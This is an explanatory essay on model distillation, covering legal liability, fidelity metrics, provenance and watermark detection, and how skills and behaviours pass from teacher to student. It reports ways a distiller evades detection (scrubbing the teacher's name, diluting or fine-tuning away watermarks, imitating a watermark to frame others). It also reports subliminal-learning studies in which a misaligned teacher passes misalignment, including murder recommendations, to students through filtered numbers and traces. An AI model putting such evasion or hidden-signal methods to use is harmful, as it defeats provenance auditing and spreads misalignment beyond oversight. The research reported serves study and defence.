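Suppose four companies each train a student model on the same 100,000 answers from the same closed teacher. The first bought a licence from the provider to distill the model, so it has done nothing wrong. The second collected the answers through its own account, broke the no-compete clause, and might owe damages. The third downloaded them from a site where users had published their chats, and it probably owes nothing under the provider's contract because it never agreed to it. The fourth had been banned, came back with stolen logins, and may have committed a crime.

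If the four companies used the same starting weights and the same training procedure, their students could end up with identical weights. A court could not tell which student was unlawful by testing them, so it would need account records, payment details and emails. Someone who later downloaded any of the four would have made no promise to the teacher's provider.

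## The view that matching behaviour is copying, and how it could be proved

The law treats the four companies with identical students differently because they got their answers in different ways. The functional view is that a model is defined by its behaviour, so a student that behaves like its teacher is a copy, however its developer got the answers. On this view, all four companies have copied the teacher. Security researchers often talk this way. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) describes an attacker as stealing "a copy" that largely agrees with the original, even though the attacker only sends queries.

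The same paper contains a good argument for this view. In a common type of neural network, you can double the weights leading into a neuron and halve those leading out without changing the network's outputs. Reordering the neurons in a layer also leaves the outputs unchanged. A thief could therefore alter many of the weights in a stolen model without changing its answer to any prompt. If copying meant having the same weights, this thief could deny having copied the model.

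### Degrees of closeness

Jagielski and colleagues rank the ways in which one model can match another, from the strictest to the loosest.

| Degree | What has to match | Can someone reach it through queries? |
|---|---|---|
| Identical weights | The architecture and every weight | No, because different weights can give the same outputs |
| Functional equivalence | The output on every possible input | They managed it for networks with two layers |
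| High fidelity | The output on most inputs of a chosen kind, mistakes included | Partly |
| Equal task accuracy | Only the share of right answers | Often |

The last two are easy to confuse. Let $t(x)$ be the teacher's answer to question $x$, $s(x)$ the student's answer, and $y$ the correct one, with questions drawn from some set $D$. Then

$$\text{accuracy}=\Pr_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[s(x)=y\big],\qquad \text{fidelity}=\Pr_{x\sim D}\big[s(x)=t(x)\big]$$

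A student that corrects its teacher's mistakes gains accuracy and loses fidelity.

Functional equivalence would be the most direct test of the functional view, but nobody could apply it to a chatbot. Jagielski and colleagues prove that checking whether two networks are equivalent is NP-hard even when both sets of weights are known, so no known method stays fast as networks grow. The remaining test is fidelity, and its result depends on the choice of $D$. For example, a student trained on a teacher's mathematical outputs may match the teacher closely on equations but hardly at all in conversation.

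It is also unclear how closely a model must match the original to count as a copy. *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) cites a study in which the attacker had the original's training data and settings, yet the best replica reached only 93.4% fidelity. A higher threshold could exclude even a second model that the original developer trained in the same way. Free text makes the problem worse, because a chatbot asked the same question twice will usually word its answers differently. Researchers therefore often compare models on multiple-choice questions.

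### Shared mistakes

Suppose two unrelated models answer 1,000 questions with ten options each. Both are 90% accurate, and their errors are independent and spread evenly over the nine wrong options. The chance that they agree on a question is

$$0.9\times 0.9+0.1\times 0.1\times\tfrac{1}{9}\approx 0.81$$

So 81% agreement is no evidence of copying. The table compares this pair with a teacher and a student that are just as accurate. The student's figures are invented.

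| | Unrelated models | Teacher and student |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 810 | 860 |
| Only one right | 180 | 80 |
| Both wrong, same answer | 1 | 50 |
| Both wrong, different answers | 9 | 10 |
| Overall agreement | 81% | 91% |
| Agreement when both are wrong | 11% | 83% |

Overall agreement rises by only ten points, but agreement on the questions both get wrong rises from a ninth to five-sixths. Two models can reach the same right answer separately because it is right, but a shared wrong answer needs another explanation. Rural planted fictitious entries in its telephone directory so that it could detect copying in the same way.

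Separately built models share many mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions and 349 on another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the first set (33% expected by chance) and 42% on the second (about 13% expected by chance). The more accurate the models were, the more their errors coincided, even across companies and architectures. On a benchmark of Colombian law, models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average (*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, 2026).

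Models train on much of the same text, so they can learn the same misconceptions. Some wrong options are also more plausible than others. If a benchmark marks a wrong option as correct, every model that answers correctly will appear to make the same mistake.

Kinship adds surprisingly little to this. In Kim and colleagues' larger dataset, having the same developer went with about 7 points more agreement on errors. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models accept the same false claim. If each accepts a share $p$ of false claims and their errors have correlation $\rho$, the rate is

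$$p^2+\rho\,p(1-p)$$

In one of their tests, which used the models' internal activity instead of their written answers, $\rho$ averaged 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. If $p$ is 10%, two models from the same family would both be wrong on 4.2% of false claims, and two from different families on 3.3%, compared with 1% if their errors were independent.

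An auditor therefore has to show that a suspect shares more mistakes with the alleged teacher than other models of similar accuracy do. Even a huge excess can be hard to interpret. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, but knew of no public link between the two models.

### Models that give another model's name

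Models sometimes give a rival's name as their own. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, for example, has responded to "hi" by identifying itself as Claude. *Who do LLMs self-identify as*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a test of 190 models with questions such as "Who are you?" in eight languages. About 60% of the models gave a wrong name at least once, although the median model did so in under 1% of its answers.

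A model getting its own name wrong is weak evidence of distillation by itself, because it is so common. Claude has called itself Qwen in Chinese and DeepSeek in Russian, and few people would conclude that Anthropic distilled either. Giving the same wrong name consistently is stronger evidence. Three of the Kimi K2 models named Claude in 95% to 100% of their wrong answers, while another company's model gave more than a dozen different wrong names. The fine-tuned versions of OLMo, an open model, consistently named ChatGPT, and OLMo 2's developers did fine-tune it on answers from OpenAI's GPT-4o.

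*Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* (2025) scored models on such slips, using prompts designed to get past a model's training about its own identity. However, a distiller can delete every mention of the teacher's name from the answers before training, so this test works best when the developer hasn't taken that step.

### Tests for altered weights

Several statistical tests can tell whether someone built a model by fine-tuning another model's weights. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) compares the two models' outputs with what chance would produce. Over 90% of the pairs it flagged were related, and it found more than 80% of the related pairs. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) relies on the fact that models remember late training examples better than early ones. If a suspect model remembers examples better the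 later they came in a developer's randomly shuffled training data, coincidence is very unlikely. For all but six of more than 40 fine-tuned models, the probability of so strong a match by chance was at most about one in a hundred million.

These tests would help against a thief who disguised a stolen file. They don't establish distillation, because a student usually starts from different weights and never sees the teacher's training data.

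### Finding the teacher from style

In *Who Taught You That?*, Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025) trained small student models, each on text from one of five teacher models, then tried to identify each student's teacher. Comparing the wording of students and teachers did barely better than guessing. Grammatical patterns, such as a determiner followed by an adjective and a noun, identified the right teacher 51% to 71% of the time, depending on the task, compared with 20% by chance.

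Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, got much better results by comparing the student with an earlier version of itself. They took each candidate teacher's answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ and calculated

$$\text{score}=\ell_R(y\mid x)-\ell_S(y\mid x)$$

where $\ell$ is the average negative log-probability per token, $S$ is the student and $R$ is the earlier version. A high score means that training made the candidate's text more probable. Across 19 students, the true teacher always came out ahead of three other candidates.

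It was harder to tell whether the list contained the true teacher. The method detected 13 of the 19 students. When Rawat and colleagues removed the true teacher from the list, the method flagged no other model as long as they had calibrated it on that teacher's other students. When they calibrated it without that teacher's students, it wrongly flagged another model in 5 of 19 cases. It also failed completely on real models distilled from DeepSeek's R1 when the auditor had R1's final answers but not its reasoning, which closed models usually hide.

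The method pointed to R1 when applied to Alibaba's QwQ-32B, which came out two months after R1. Rawat and colleagues treat this result as preliminary. Even if it is right, DeepSeek's terms allow other developers to train on R1's outputs.

An auditor often has no earlier version of the student and sees only text. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) addresses this case by again using grammar patterns, but it measures whether the student is closer to a candidate teacher than the other candidates are. The method correctly traced 12 public models to R1, even though other developers had trained them further after the distillation. In a controlled test, it identified the teacher of 18 out of 19 mathematics students and 15 out of 19 conversation students. When the true teacher was removed from the list of candidates, it wrongly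 identified no other model.

The method made no errors in 19 trials, which is encouraging, but a method with a true error rate of 15% would also make none about one time in twenty. Jang and colleagues warn that closely related candidates are hard to tell apart, that later fine-tuning can hide the teacher, and that nobody should treat the result as conclusive.

The newest models can guess which lab's model wrote a text without any special method. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 stories and articles written by 34 models. It named the right lab for 98% of the texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models, but for at most 35% of those from the other eight labs. It usually mistook Kimi K3's writing for Claude's and the writing of Alibaba's Qwen3.8 models for GPT's. Desai and colleagues suggest distillation as a possible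 reason. Another possible reason is that Opus 5.5 had seen less text from the smaller labs and guessed the well-known name that seemed closest.

### Watermarks that survive training

A provider can also mark its text in advance. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) explains that a language model often has several equally good options for the next word and picks one using a random number. A watermark replaces that number with one calculated from a secret key and the preceding few words. Readers don't notice the difference, but anyone with the key can check whether the word choices fit it.

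*Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (Sander and Fernandez, 2024) showed that students pick up traces of the watermark. An auditor with access to the student's weights could detect the training even when only 5% of the student's data was watermarked, with a less than one in 100,000 probability of getting such a result by chance. Detection is harder when the auditor sees only the student's text. *Watermark Basins* (Chang, Elsahar and colleagues, 2026) studied that case with 1,200 students distilled from one teacher on mathematical reasoning.

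Their test has three steps:

1. The auditor collects the suspect's answers, and the teacher's answers under the real key and under 999 decoy keys that nobody has used.
2. For each set of answers, the auditor calculates how the weights of a separate small model would have to change to make those answers more likely. Removing the changes that ordinary models' answers also produce leaves mostly the effect of the key.
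3. The auditor ranks the 1,000 keys by how closely their changes match the suspect's.

For a model that never trained on the watermarked text, the real key is no more likely to rank first than any decoy, so the false-positive rate is 0.1% by design. At that rate, the test detected 79% of students when the watermark depended on the shortest stretch of text and 45% when it depended on the longest. The older method detected 29% and 1.3%, respectively.

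A low false positive rate matters when an auditor checks many models. Suppose 10 models out of 100 are students of a certain teacher. A test that detects 79% of students with a 0.1% false positive rate would flag about eight of them and probably none of the other 90 models. With a 15% false positive rate, it would also flag about 13 of the other 90.

A distiller can avoid detection in several ways. In the harder setting, detection was no better than chance when 10% or less of the training text carried the watermark. Fine-tuning the students further on unmarked reasoning text brought detection down to chance even in the easier setting. Testing the mathematics students on ordinary chat also revealed almost nothing, so the auditor has to guess which skill the distiller wanted.

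Claude's watermark has further gaps for this purpose. Anthropic introduced it in August 2026 to comply with the EU's AI Act, so it could not have marked the answers collected in the distillation campaigns that Anthropic alleged in February 2026. The watermark is also sparse in factual statements and code, because often only one word or symbol is correct. Code was one of the alleged targets of those campaigns. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, some older models may not carry the watermark reliably when a customer changes the sampling settings.

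### Model-written text on the public web

Model-written text appears on forums, in code repositories and in shared datasets, as well as in chat collections like ShareGPT, so a developer may train on it unintentionally. Soon after ChatGPT's release, almost any model trained as an assistant tended to say that OpenAI had made it, probably because most web text about AI assistants was about ChatGPT. A model can pick up grammar and mistakes in the same way.

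Most of these tests therefore detect exposure to a teacher's text but don't show how the developer got it. In one of Rawat and colleagues' experiments, the teacher became identifiable after only 32 training examples. Those examples came in a final round of fine-tuning, where each has far more influence than one page among billions in pretraining. But innocent exposure could happen in fine-tuning too, if a developer used a public dataset that contains the teacher's text.

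A watermark test that cannot detect small amounts of marked text will not flag a developer who merely scraped the web, but it will also miss a distiller who mixes the teacher's answers with other text. Watermarks could also be used to frame a developer. *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (2023) points out that someone could imitate a provider's watermark, and a student trained on the fake text might then test positive.

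### Proof in court

In copyright law, the standard way to prove copying without a witness is to show that the defendant had access to the work and that the two works are similar in ways that suggest copying. The defendant can reply that it created its work independently. Both kinds of evidence are weaker for chatbots, because anyone can open an account and unrelated models are similar anyway. Account records like those Anthropic relies on are much stronger evidence of access.

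A trade secret plaintiff has to show that the defendant acquired, disclosed or used the secret, and use is hard to detect inside a model. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* describes two cases in which plaintiffs supported a claim of use with evidence from outside the product. In *Autodesk v. ZWCAD*, the judge let the claim proceed because the rival's software had "identical idiosyncrasies and bugs". In *WeRide v. Kun Huang*, a self-driving car company demonstrated advanced abilities ten weeks after its founder's colleague had left WeRide. An expert called this impossible without WeRide's code. The rival had also mounted its radar in the same unusual place as WeRide.

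Both kinds of evidence are weaker against an AI lab. Kim and colleagues found that unrelated models share bugs, and so many labs improve so quickly that a sudden advance isn't suspicious. A watermark is closer in strength to the Autodesk evidence, because no developer would arrive at a rival's secret key independently.

Statistical evidence may matter most at the start of a lawsuit. In February 2026 a judge dismissed xAI's claim that OpenAI had taken its secrets through former xAI employees, because xAI hadn't plausibly alleged that OpenAI itself acquired or used them. A provider with a strong test result would have more to put in its complaint. If the case went ahead, the court could order the defendant to hand over its training files, and finding the teacher's answers in them would be better proof than any test on the student.

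### Likeness without copying

The functional view is right about the consequences. A customer who switches to a cheaper student doesn't care how its developer trained it, and a student that gives dangerous advice is equally dangerous whatever its history. But likeness fails as a definition of copying. Two separately built models that answer every question in an exam correctly have a fidelity of 100% on that exam, so the better models get, the more of them would count as copies of each other. The likeness between two models, such as Kimi and Claude, is also the same in both directions, so only dates and records can show which came first.

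Copying can also leave little resemblance. A lab might train its model on a million answers from a rival's model, then fine-tune it until every test for copying comes back negative. The law doesn't treat matching behaviour as enough, since World Programming set out to reproduce the outputs of SAS's software and still won on copyright.

*Stemma* (2026), which describes another test for related models, defines the relationship by descent. Two models are related if they are the same or if one derives from the other, and unrelated otherwise, however similar their training or performance. Descent is the better starting point, but under this definition a student that learned almost nothing from its teacher is as related to it as one that learned nearly everything. A workable definition needs to require both that the student behaves like the teacher in some respect and that it wouldn't if its developer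 had left the teacher's answers out of its training.

A developer can test this by retraining the student without those answers, which is easy for a small model but very expensive for a large one. The result may differ between behaviours. Without the teacher's reply about the slow script, the student would almost certainly still have learned that sets are faster to search than lists, but it might delete the old file without asking.

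## How far facts and skills pass to the student

By the definition just given, a student copies its teacher only if the teacher's answers changed how it behaves. Researchers have tested this for facts and skills by training similar models with and without a teacher's output. In the 2023 tests, the students gained little except a writing style. Training on reasoning traces has since passed on a lot of skill, but there is much less evidence that it passes on many facts.

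### Students that sounded like ChatGPT

Soon after ChatGPT's release, developers trained small open models on its answers and reported that the models had almost caught up with it. Vicuna's developers claimed 90% of ChatGPT's quality. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) tested such claims by fine-tuning models with 1.5 to 13 billion weights on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output, including about 50,000 conversations from ShareGPT. In a blind comparison, crowd workers rated about 70% of the students' answers as good as ChatGPT's or better.

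The raters were mostly responding to style. Before training on ChatGPT's outputs, a LLaMA model wrote a list in only 13% of the cases where ChatGPT did, and afterwards it did so in 81%. When asked how one machine-learning method improves on another, the best student gave an overview, a list of differences and a summary, as ChatGPT had, but the content was completely wrong. Training on more ChatGPT conversations did not improve scores on tests of factual recall, coding and general knowledge, and sometimes lowered them. Starting from a larger model improved the scores far more than adding conversations did.

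Gudibande and colleagues concluded that a model gets its knowledge and abilities mainly from pretraining, the long first stage in which it learns from billions of pages, and that fine-tuning mostly teaches it to use them. If that were always true, a distiller would take little of value. But their student models were weak by later standards and learned from ordinary chatbot answers, which include little of the reasoning behind them.

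### What reasoning traces changed

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a more direct test. DeepSeek trained two copies of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B, a model with 32 billion weights. One copy went through more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and science problems. The other had no reinforcement learning and trained on 800,000 samples that R1 generated.

| Test | Reinforcement learning | Distillation from R1 |
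|---|---|---|
| AIME'24 (competition mathematics) | 47.0% | 72.6% |
| MATH-500 (easier competition mathematics) | 91.6% | 94.3% |
| GPQA Diamond (PhD-level science) | 55.0% | 62.1% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 40.2% | 57.2% |

Because both copies started from the same model, the gap is a fair estimate of what R1's text added. DeepSeek might have narrowed the gap with more computing power or a better reinforcement learning method. But distillation also outperformed reinforcement learning in a later comparison by Qwen3's developers.

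R1 could pass on this skill only because DeepSeek had first trained it with reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning raised the AIME'24 score of a related model, R1-Zero, from 15.6% to 77.9% without any worked examples to imitate. R1 scored 79.8%, higher than all six students DeepSeek distilled from it. Even the smallest student, with 1.5 billion weights, scored 28.9%, about three times the score of OpenAI's GPT-4o.

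A student may need very few traces. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, collected about 59,000 questions, had Google's Gemini write a reasoning trace and an answer for each, and selected 1,000 examples that were difficult, varied and well formatted. They fine-tuned a version of the same 32-billion-weight Qwen model on these for 26 minutes, using 16 processors. This raised its score on AIME'24 from 8 of the 30 problems to 15. When they also made it reason for longer, by adding the word "Wait" each time it was about to stop, it solved 17, compared with Gemini's 18. Training on all 59,000 examples was hardly any better than training on the selected 1,000, but 1,000 examples picked at random gave much worse results.

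A thousand examples can't contain much mathematics that the student had never met. They more likely taught it to apply what it knew at greater length and to check its work. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, found something similar with 17,000 traces from R1. Their student went from 16.7% to 56.7% on AIME'24. On another mathematics test, it did about as well as the untrained model would have done with 2 to 16 attempts at each problem and someone to pick out the right answer. (Muennighoff and colleagues measured the same untrained model at 26.7% on AIME'24, so scores from different papers are only roughly comparable.)

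*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) suggests that distillation can also teach a student new ways to reason. It compares how many problems different models solve at least once in repeated attempts. Reinforcement learning made a model more reliable at problems it could already sometimes solve, whereas a model with 7 billion weights that DeepSeek had distilled from R1 kept a clear lead over its base model. The amount of training may explain why DeepSeek's student gained more than Li and colleagues' student, since the first learned from 800,000 samples and the second from 17,000.

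### Wrong answers and shuffled steps

Li and colleagues also tested which part of a trace the student learns from. They took 4,618 traces with correct answers from QwQ-32B-Preview, an open-weight reasoning model, damaged them in various ways, and trained a fresh copy of the student on each damaged set.

Some changes affected the content of the traces. In one set they replaced digits with random ones, so a line might read "1+1=3". In another they removed sentences containing words such as "wait" and "but", which often mark a revision in the reasoning. They also trained a student on an equal number of traces that ended in wrong answers.

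Li and colleagues also changed the structure of the traces. They had another model divide each trace into steps, with a new step at each self-check, backtrack or change of direction. They then shuffled the steps, deleted them, or replaced them with steps from other problems, leaving the final written solution intact each time.

| What the student trained on | Average score on four mathematics tests |
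|---|---|
| Nothing (the original model) | 56.7% |
| Intact traces | 66.3% |
| Traces with wrong answers | 63.1% |
| Traces without "wait", "but" and similar sentences | 63.0% |
| Traces with 70% of digits randomised | 62.0% |
| Traces with all digits randomised | 2.7% |
| Traces with all steps shuffled | 56.1% |
| Traces with all steps deleted, leaving the solution | 49.5% |
| Traces with all steps taken from other problems | 44.5% |

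Students trained on wrong answers kept about two-thirds of the gain, while students trained on shuffled steps kept none. The shuffled steps still taught the style of reasoning. Over 92% of that student's responses opened with a word like "Wait" or "Alternatively", before there was anything to reconsider. The student trained on steps from other problems would write "Case 2" without having written "Case 1".

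The student trained only on finished solutions did worse than the original model. That may help explain why models trained on ChatGPT's answers in 2023 learned so little from them. Li and colleagues got a similar result when they trained a student on short worked solutions, and its score on MATH-500 fell from 84.8% to 70.4%.

Small differences in the table should be read with caution, because one AIME problem is worth more than three points on that test. Damaging the structure had larger effects, which grew with the amount of damage. The average fell to 62.3% when a third of the steps were shuffled and to 57.2% when two-thirds were. The student can still learn from steps with many errors if enough of the arithmetic makes sense, but randomising every digit ruined its performance. Li and colleagues therefore go too far in concluding that the content of individual steps has "minimal impact".

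### Method and wording

These results support the view that distillation takes only ideas. The student kept most of its gain without the teacher's typical phrases or most of the teacher's correct figures. It needed the steps to follow a certain order, in which the model tries an approach, checks the result, and goes back if it fails. US copyright law does not protect procedures like that.

However, Li and colleagues never reworded the traces, so even the damaged sets still contained most of QwQ's own sentences. Training a student on thorough paraphrases would better test whether the wording matters. The order of points in a text can also be part of its protected expression, as the EU's Court of Justice said of SAS's manual, although the problem probably determines the order of most reasoning.

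The results also support the view that distillation takes something the provider invested in and kept secret. The most useful part of a reasoning trace seems to be the checks and dead ends, which a finished answer leaves out and which providers of closed models hide. A distiller doesn't need to know whether the teacher's answers are right. Only 53.6% of Gemini's answers were correct in the dataset that Muennighoff and colleagues used.

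A small number of traces could matter in a trade secret case. OpenAI's complaint against Moonshot involved only 16,000 requests, but Li and colleagues raised their student's average score from 54.2% to 69.4% with about that many traces from R1. If OpenAI's interface had returned full traces, those requests could have been enough to teach a model a great deal. But R1 and QwQ show their reasoning openly, so a provider would struggle to claim the general habit of checking and backtracking as its secret.

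### Learning new facts

Gudibande and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether a student learns facts from a teacher's answers. On Natural Questions, a set of short factual questions about topics on Wikipedia, their 13-billion-weight student scored 20% before training and 15% after training on general ChatGPT conversations. They then had ChatGPT write about 6,000 questions and answers in the style of the test, and trained another copy of the original student on those. That copy scored 27%, close to ChatGPT's 31%.

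Training on targeted questions helped, but the student may not have learned many new facts from them. The training questions were similar to the test questions but mostly not the same, so much of the gain probably came from the student learning to give short answers from what it already knew. Gudibande and colleagues warn that training a student on facts it doesn't know may teach it to guess.

The experiments with reasoning traces also suggest that better test scores don't require new facts. Li and colleagues tested their students on MMLU, which has multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects. Training on 7,000 traces about mathematics and programming raised the original model's score from 74.1% to 79.8%, even though the teacher, QwQ, scored only 71.2%. Those traces would have taught it little history or law, so it was probably making better use of facts it already had. Training on 17,000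 traces from R1 instead lowered the score slightly, to 73.0%, so the benefit isn't reliable.

An example that teaches a method is also useful on more tasks than one that teaches a fact. A method for finding slow code works on many scripts, but learning the date of one battle doesn't teach a student the dates of others. To take a teacher's knowledge of history, a distiller would have to ask about one event after another, and would usually do better to train the student on the books and web pages the teacher learned from. The teacher can be the better source when the facts aren't public or when it has worked out something new.

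### Repeating what the teacher memorised

A student might also learn exact passages that its teacher memorised. That would matter to songwriters whose lyrics the teacher repeats, and to providers whose human-written sample answers end up in a rival's model.

Dankers and Raunak (2025), in *Memorization Inheritance in Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation for Neural Machine Translation*, looked for this in translation models. They trained a large teacher on 12 to 48 million sentence pairs, depending on the languages, and a smaller student on the teacher's translations of the same source sentences. For comparison, they trained another model of the student's size on the original translations.

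The student was trained on an original translation only when the teacher reproduced it exactly, which happened for 18.4% of them on average. Yet the student reproduced 3.4% more of the originals than the comparison model, which had trained on all of them. Of the translations each model reproduced, the share it could complete from three-quarters of the source sentence or less was 57% higher for the student. One student, given the words "Electrical industry in Dominican", added the name of a website that appeared in the rest of the original sentence but not in that prompt.

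In *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*, Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026) got a more reassuring result. They fine-tuned a teacher with 12 billion weights on a million passages from the web and distilled it into a student with 1.4 billion. They gave each model the first 50 tokens of a passage and checked whether it wrote the next 50 exactly. The teacher did so for 0.33% of the passages, an ordinary model of the student's size for 0.17%, and the student for 0.07%.

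That last figure was the same whether the student learned from the teacher's probabilities or from its written text. But the student that learned from written text, which is what a rival can buy, reproduced 50 of the passages that the teacher had memorised and the ordinary model hadn't, compared with 18 for the student that learned from probabilities.

The two studies differ on whether distillation makes a model memorise more than ordinary training does. This may be because the translation models were trained from scratch, while Borkar and colleagues fine-tuned models that had already been trained on a lot of text. In both studies the students memorised less than their teachers, but they still memorised some text. Both studies also tested students with passages from the teacher's own training data. A rival rarely has those passages, and a rival that prompts the teacher mainly about code would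 collect few song lyrics.

Low rates don't rule out a lawsuit, because a songwriter needs to find only one song. DeepSeek reports that R1, a popular teacher, didn't refuse when asked for the lyrics of "What a Wonderful World". A distiller can reduce the risk by filtering out passages that the student is likely to memorise. When Borkar and colleagues removed the 706 passages that their student had memorised and repeated the distillation, the new student memorised only four. They could also predict which passages a student would memorise, mainly from how well the text compresses, which a distiller can measure without access to the teacher.

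### How much of a rival's progress distillation explains

Laboratory experiments show what distillation can do, but not how much the companies accused of it have gained from it. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026) draws on more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. In a November 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and built 10,750 bilingual examples to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. In 2025, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese. In February 2026, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong and the delivery company Meituan described using GPT-4o to plan how several AI agents should divide up programming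 work, and training a smaller model on the plans.

A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation was attractive because one expensive query could be used repeatedly. The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that relying too much on distillation could leave developers dependent on other companies' breakthroughs.

The documents are good evidence that the practice is common and increasingly organised, but weaker evidence about China's best models. These three projects used OpenAI models from 2024 or earlier, and two of them trained smaller models. However, researchers publish work they are willing to discuss, so a company's most valuable distillation could be missing from the public record.

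An unnamed US official told Reuters that the US government considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two unnamed people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed and said it was one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

The blog post *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) sides with the doubters, arguing that a leading model's output gives a student a very good start in reasoning but is "far from being the primary driver" of Chinese progress. DeepSeek's account of R1 fits this description. The company first trained the model on a few thousand reasoning examples, then relied mainly on reinforcement learning, which works only if a model sometimes succeeds.

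R1-Zero may not show that a lab can do without a teacher altogether, because the web pages DeepSeek used for pretraining contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek acknowledges this but says it didn't add any deliberately. It therefore tried reinforcement learning on Qwen2-Math-7B, which came out before the first reasoning model, OpenAI's o1. After this training, the model scored 22.3% on AIME'24, compared with 7.9% for the version that Alibaba had fine-tuned in the ordinary way. So a lab can develop some reasoning without a reasoning model to learn from, but a good teacher saves a lot of work. A newer Qwen model of the same size scored 55.5% after distillation from R1.

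Sokhansanj points out that in February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek of far fewer exchanges than Moonshot or MiniMax, although DeepSeek is among China's strongest labs. This suggests that a lab's success doesn't depend on how many answers it collects. But distillation may still have contributed a lot to DeepSeek's models, because a thousand well-chosen traces were enough to transform the student in *s1*. Anthropic also later reported a much larger count for DeepSeek, which weakens the comparison.

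Some of the disagreement is about what would happen if labs could no longer get answers from models such as Claude and GPT. Interconnected's *why do some chinese ai labs distill* predicts a temporary setback that would hurt independent labs most, because large technology companies such as Xiaomi and ByteDance have plenty of their own data. Lambert notes in *How distillation is used today* that the best open-weight models are now strong enough to serve as teachers, so a developer may not need Claude or GPT. Using open-weight teachers also makes it harder to trace where a skill came from. If the teacher learned partly from Claude, its students may benefit from Claude without ever querying it.

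The official's claim more plausibly explains how Chinese labs stay close behind than how they might take the lead. The students distilled from R1 and Gemini came close to their teachers on AIME'24 but didn't overtake them. A lab that only distilled would probably remain slightly behind, while one that added its own reinforcement learning could go further. Sokhansanj suggests that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, should study how much distillation contributes. The clearest test would be to retrain a leading model without the American models' answers, but only the accused companies have the data to do it.

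## How habits of behaviour pass to the student

A student that has learned its teacher's method for finding slow code may still delete an old file without asking. Whether it asks first depends on its behavioural policy, which a test of skill doesn't measure. In experiments, students have acquired part of their teacher's policy, sometimes from answers that contained no example of the behaviour they picked up.

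### Habits that show in the text

In the simplest cases, the habit is visible in the teacher's answers. *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) describes an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on 40,000 chemistry traces from Moonshot's Kimi K3. Before this training, the Qwen model backtracked about 12 times per 1,000 tokens. Afterwards it backtracked 0.27 times, close to the 0.23 in Kimi K3's traces. Kimi K3 may have backtracked so rarely because the prompt asked for a concise trace under fixed headings and included the recorded product of the reaction. The student may therefore have copied a habit that came from the prompt and not from Kimi K3's usual way of reasoning.

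Some visible habits pass to the student more fully than others. *Agent trajectories as programs* (2026) compares Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a student trained on records of Claude fixing software bugs. The student used every type of action Claude did, but its successful runs shared only about a fifth of Claude's patterns of tool use, and its failed runs shared almost as many. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) found that models distilled from reasoning teachers gave stereotyped answers to harmless prompts 10.5% of the time, compared with 4.9% for ordinary assistants. The difference in toxic answers was smaller, at 20.3% for the distilled models and 17.7% for ordinary assistants.

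A distiller can look for habits like these and delete the sentences that show them. That doesn't work when the teacher's text contains no visible sign of the habit.

### Number sequences that carry a preference

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, studied what they call subliminal learning, in which a student picks up a teacher's trait from text whose meaning is unrelated to that trait. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the user's messages) saying that it loved owls and thought about them all the time. They then asked it to continue lists of numbers. They collected 30,000 replies, removed any that strayed from the required format, and kept a random 10,000 of the rest. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano on those replies, without the owl prompt.

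The student answered 50 differently worded questions about its favourite animal. The original model named the owl 12% of the time, and the student more than 60%. Results were similar for other animals and several trees. Students trained on numbers from a model without the owl prompt showed no such shift, so practice at continuing number lists wasn't the cause. An untrained copy given the owl-prompted model's number sequences in its prompt didn't change its preference either.

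Cloud and colleagues also tested a more worrying trait, misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to write insecure code, which earlier research had shown can make a model give harmful or antisocial answers on unrelated subjects. They filtered this teacher's number sequences in the same way and also removed any that contained one of 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The student gave misaligned answers to neutral prompts like "hey I feel bored" almost 10% of the time, compared with less than 1% for students of well-behaved teachers.

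Reasoning traces about school mathematics had a similar effect. Cloud and colleagues discarded every trace with a wrong answer and every trace that another model rated as suspicious, which removed 56% of the misaligned teacher's output. The student trained on the remaining traces still gave misaligned answers about 8% of the time, including some that recommended murder.

### Why the starting weights matter

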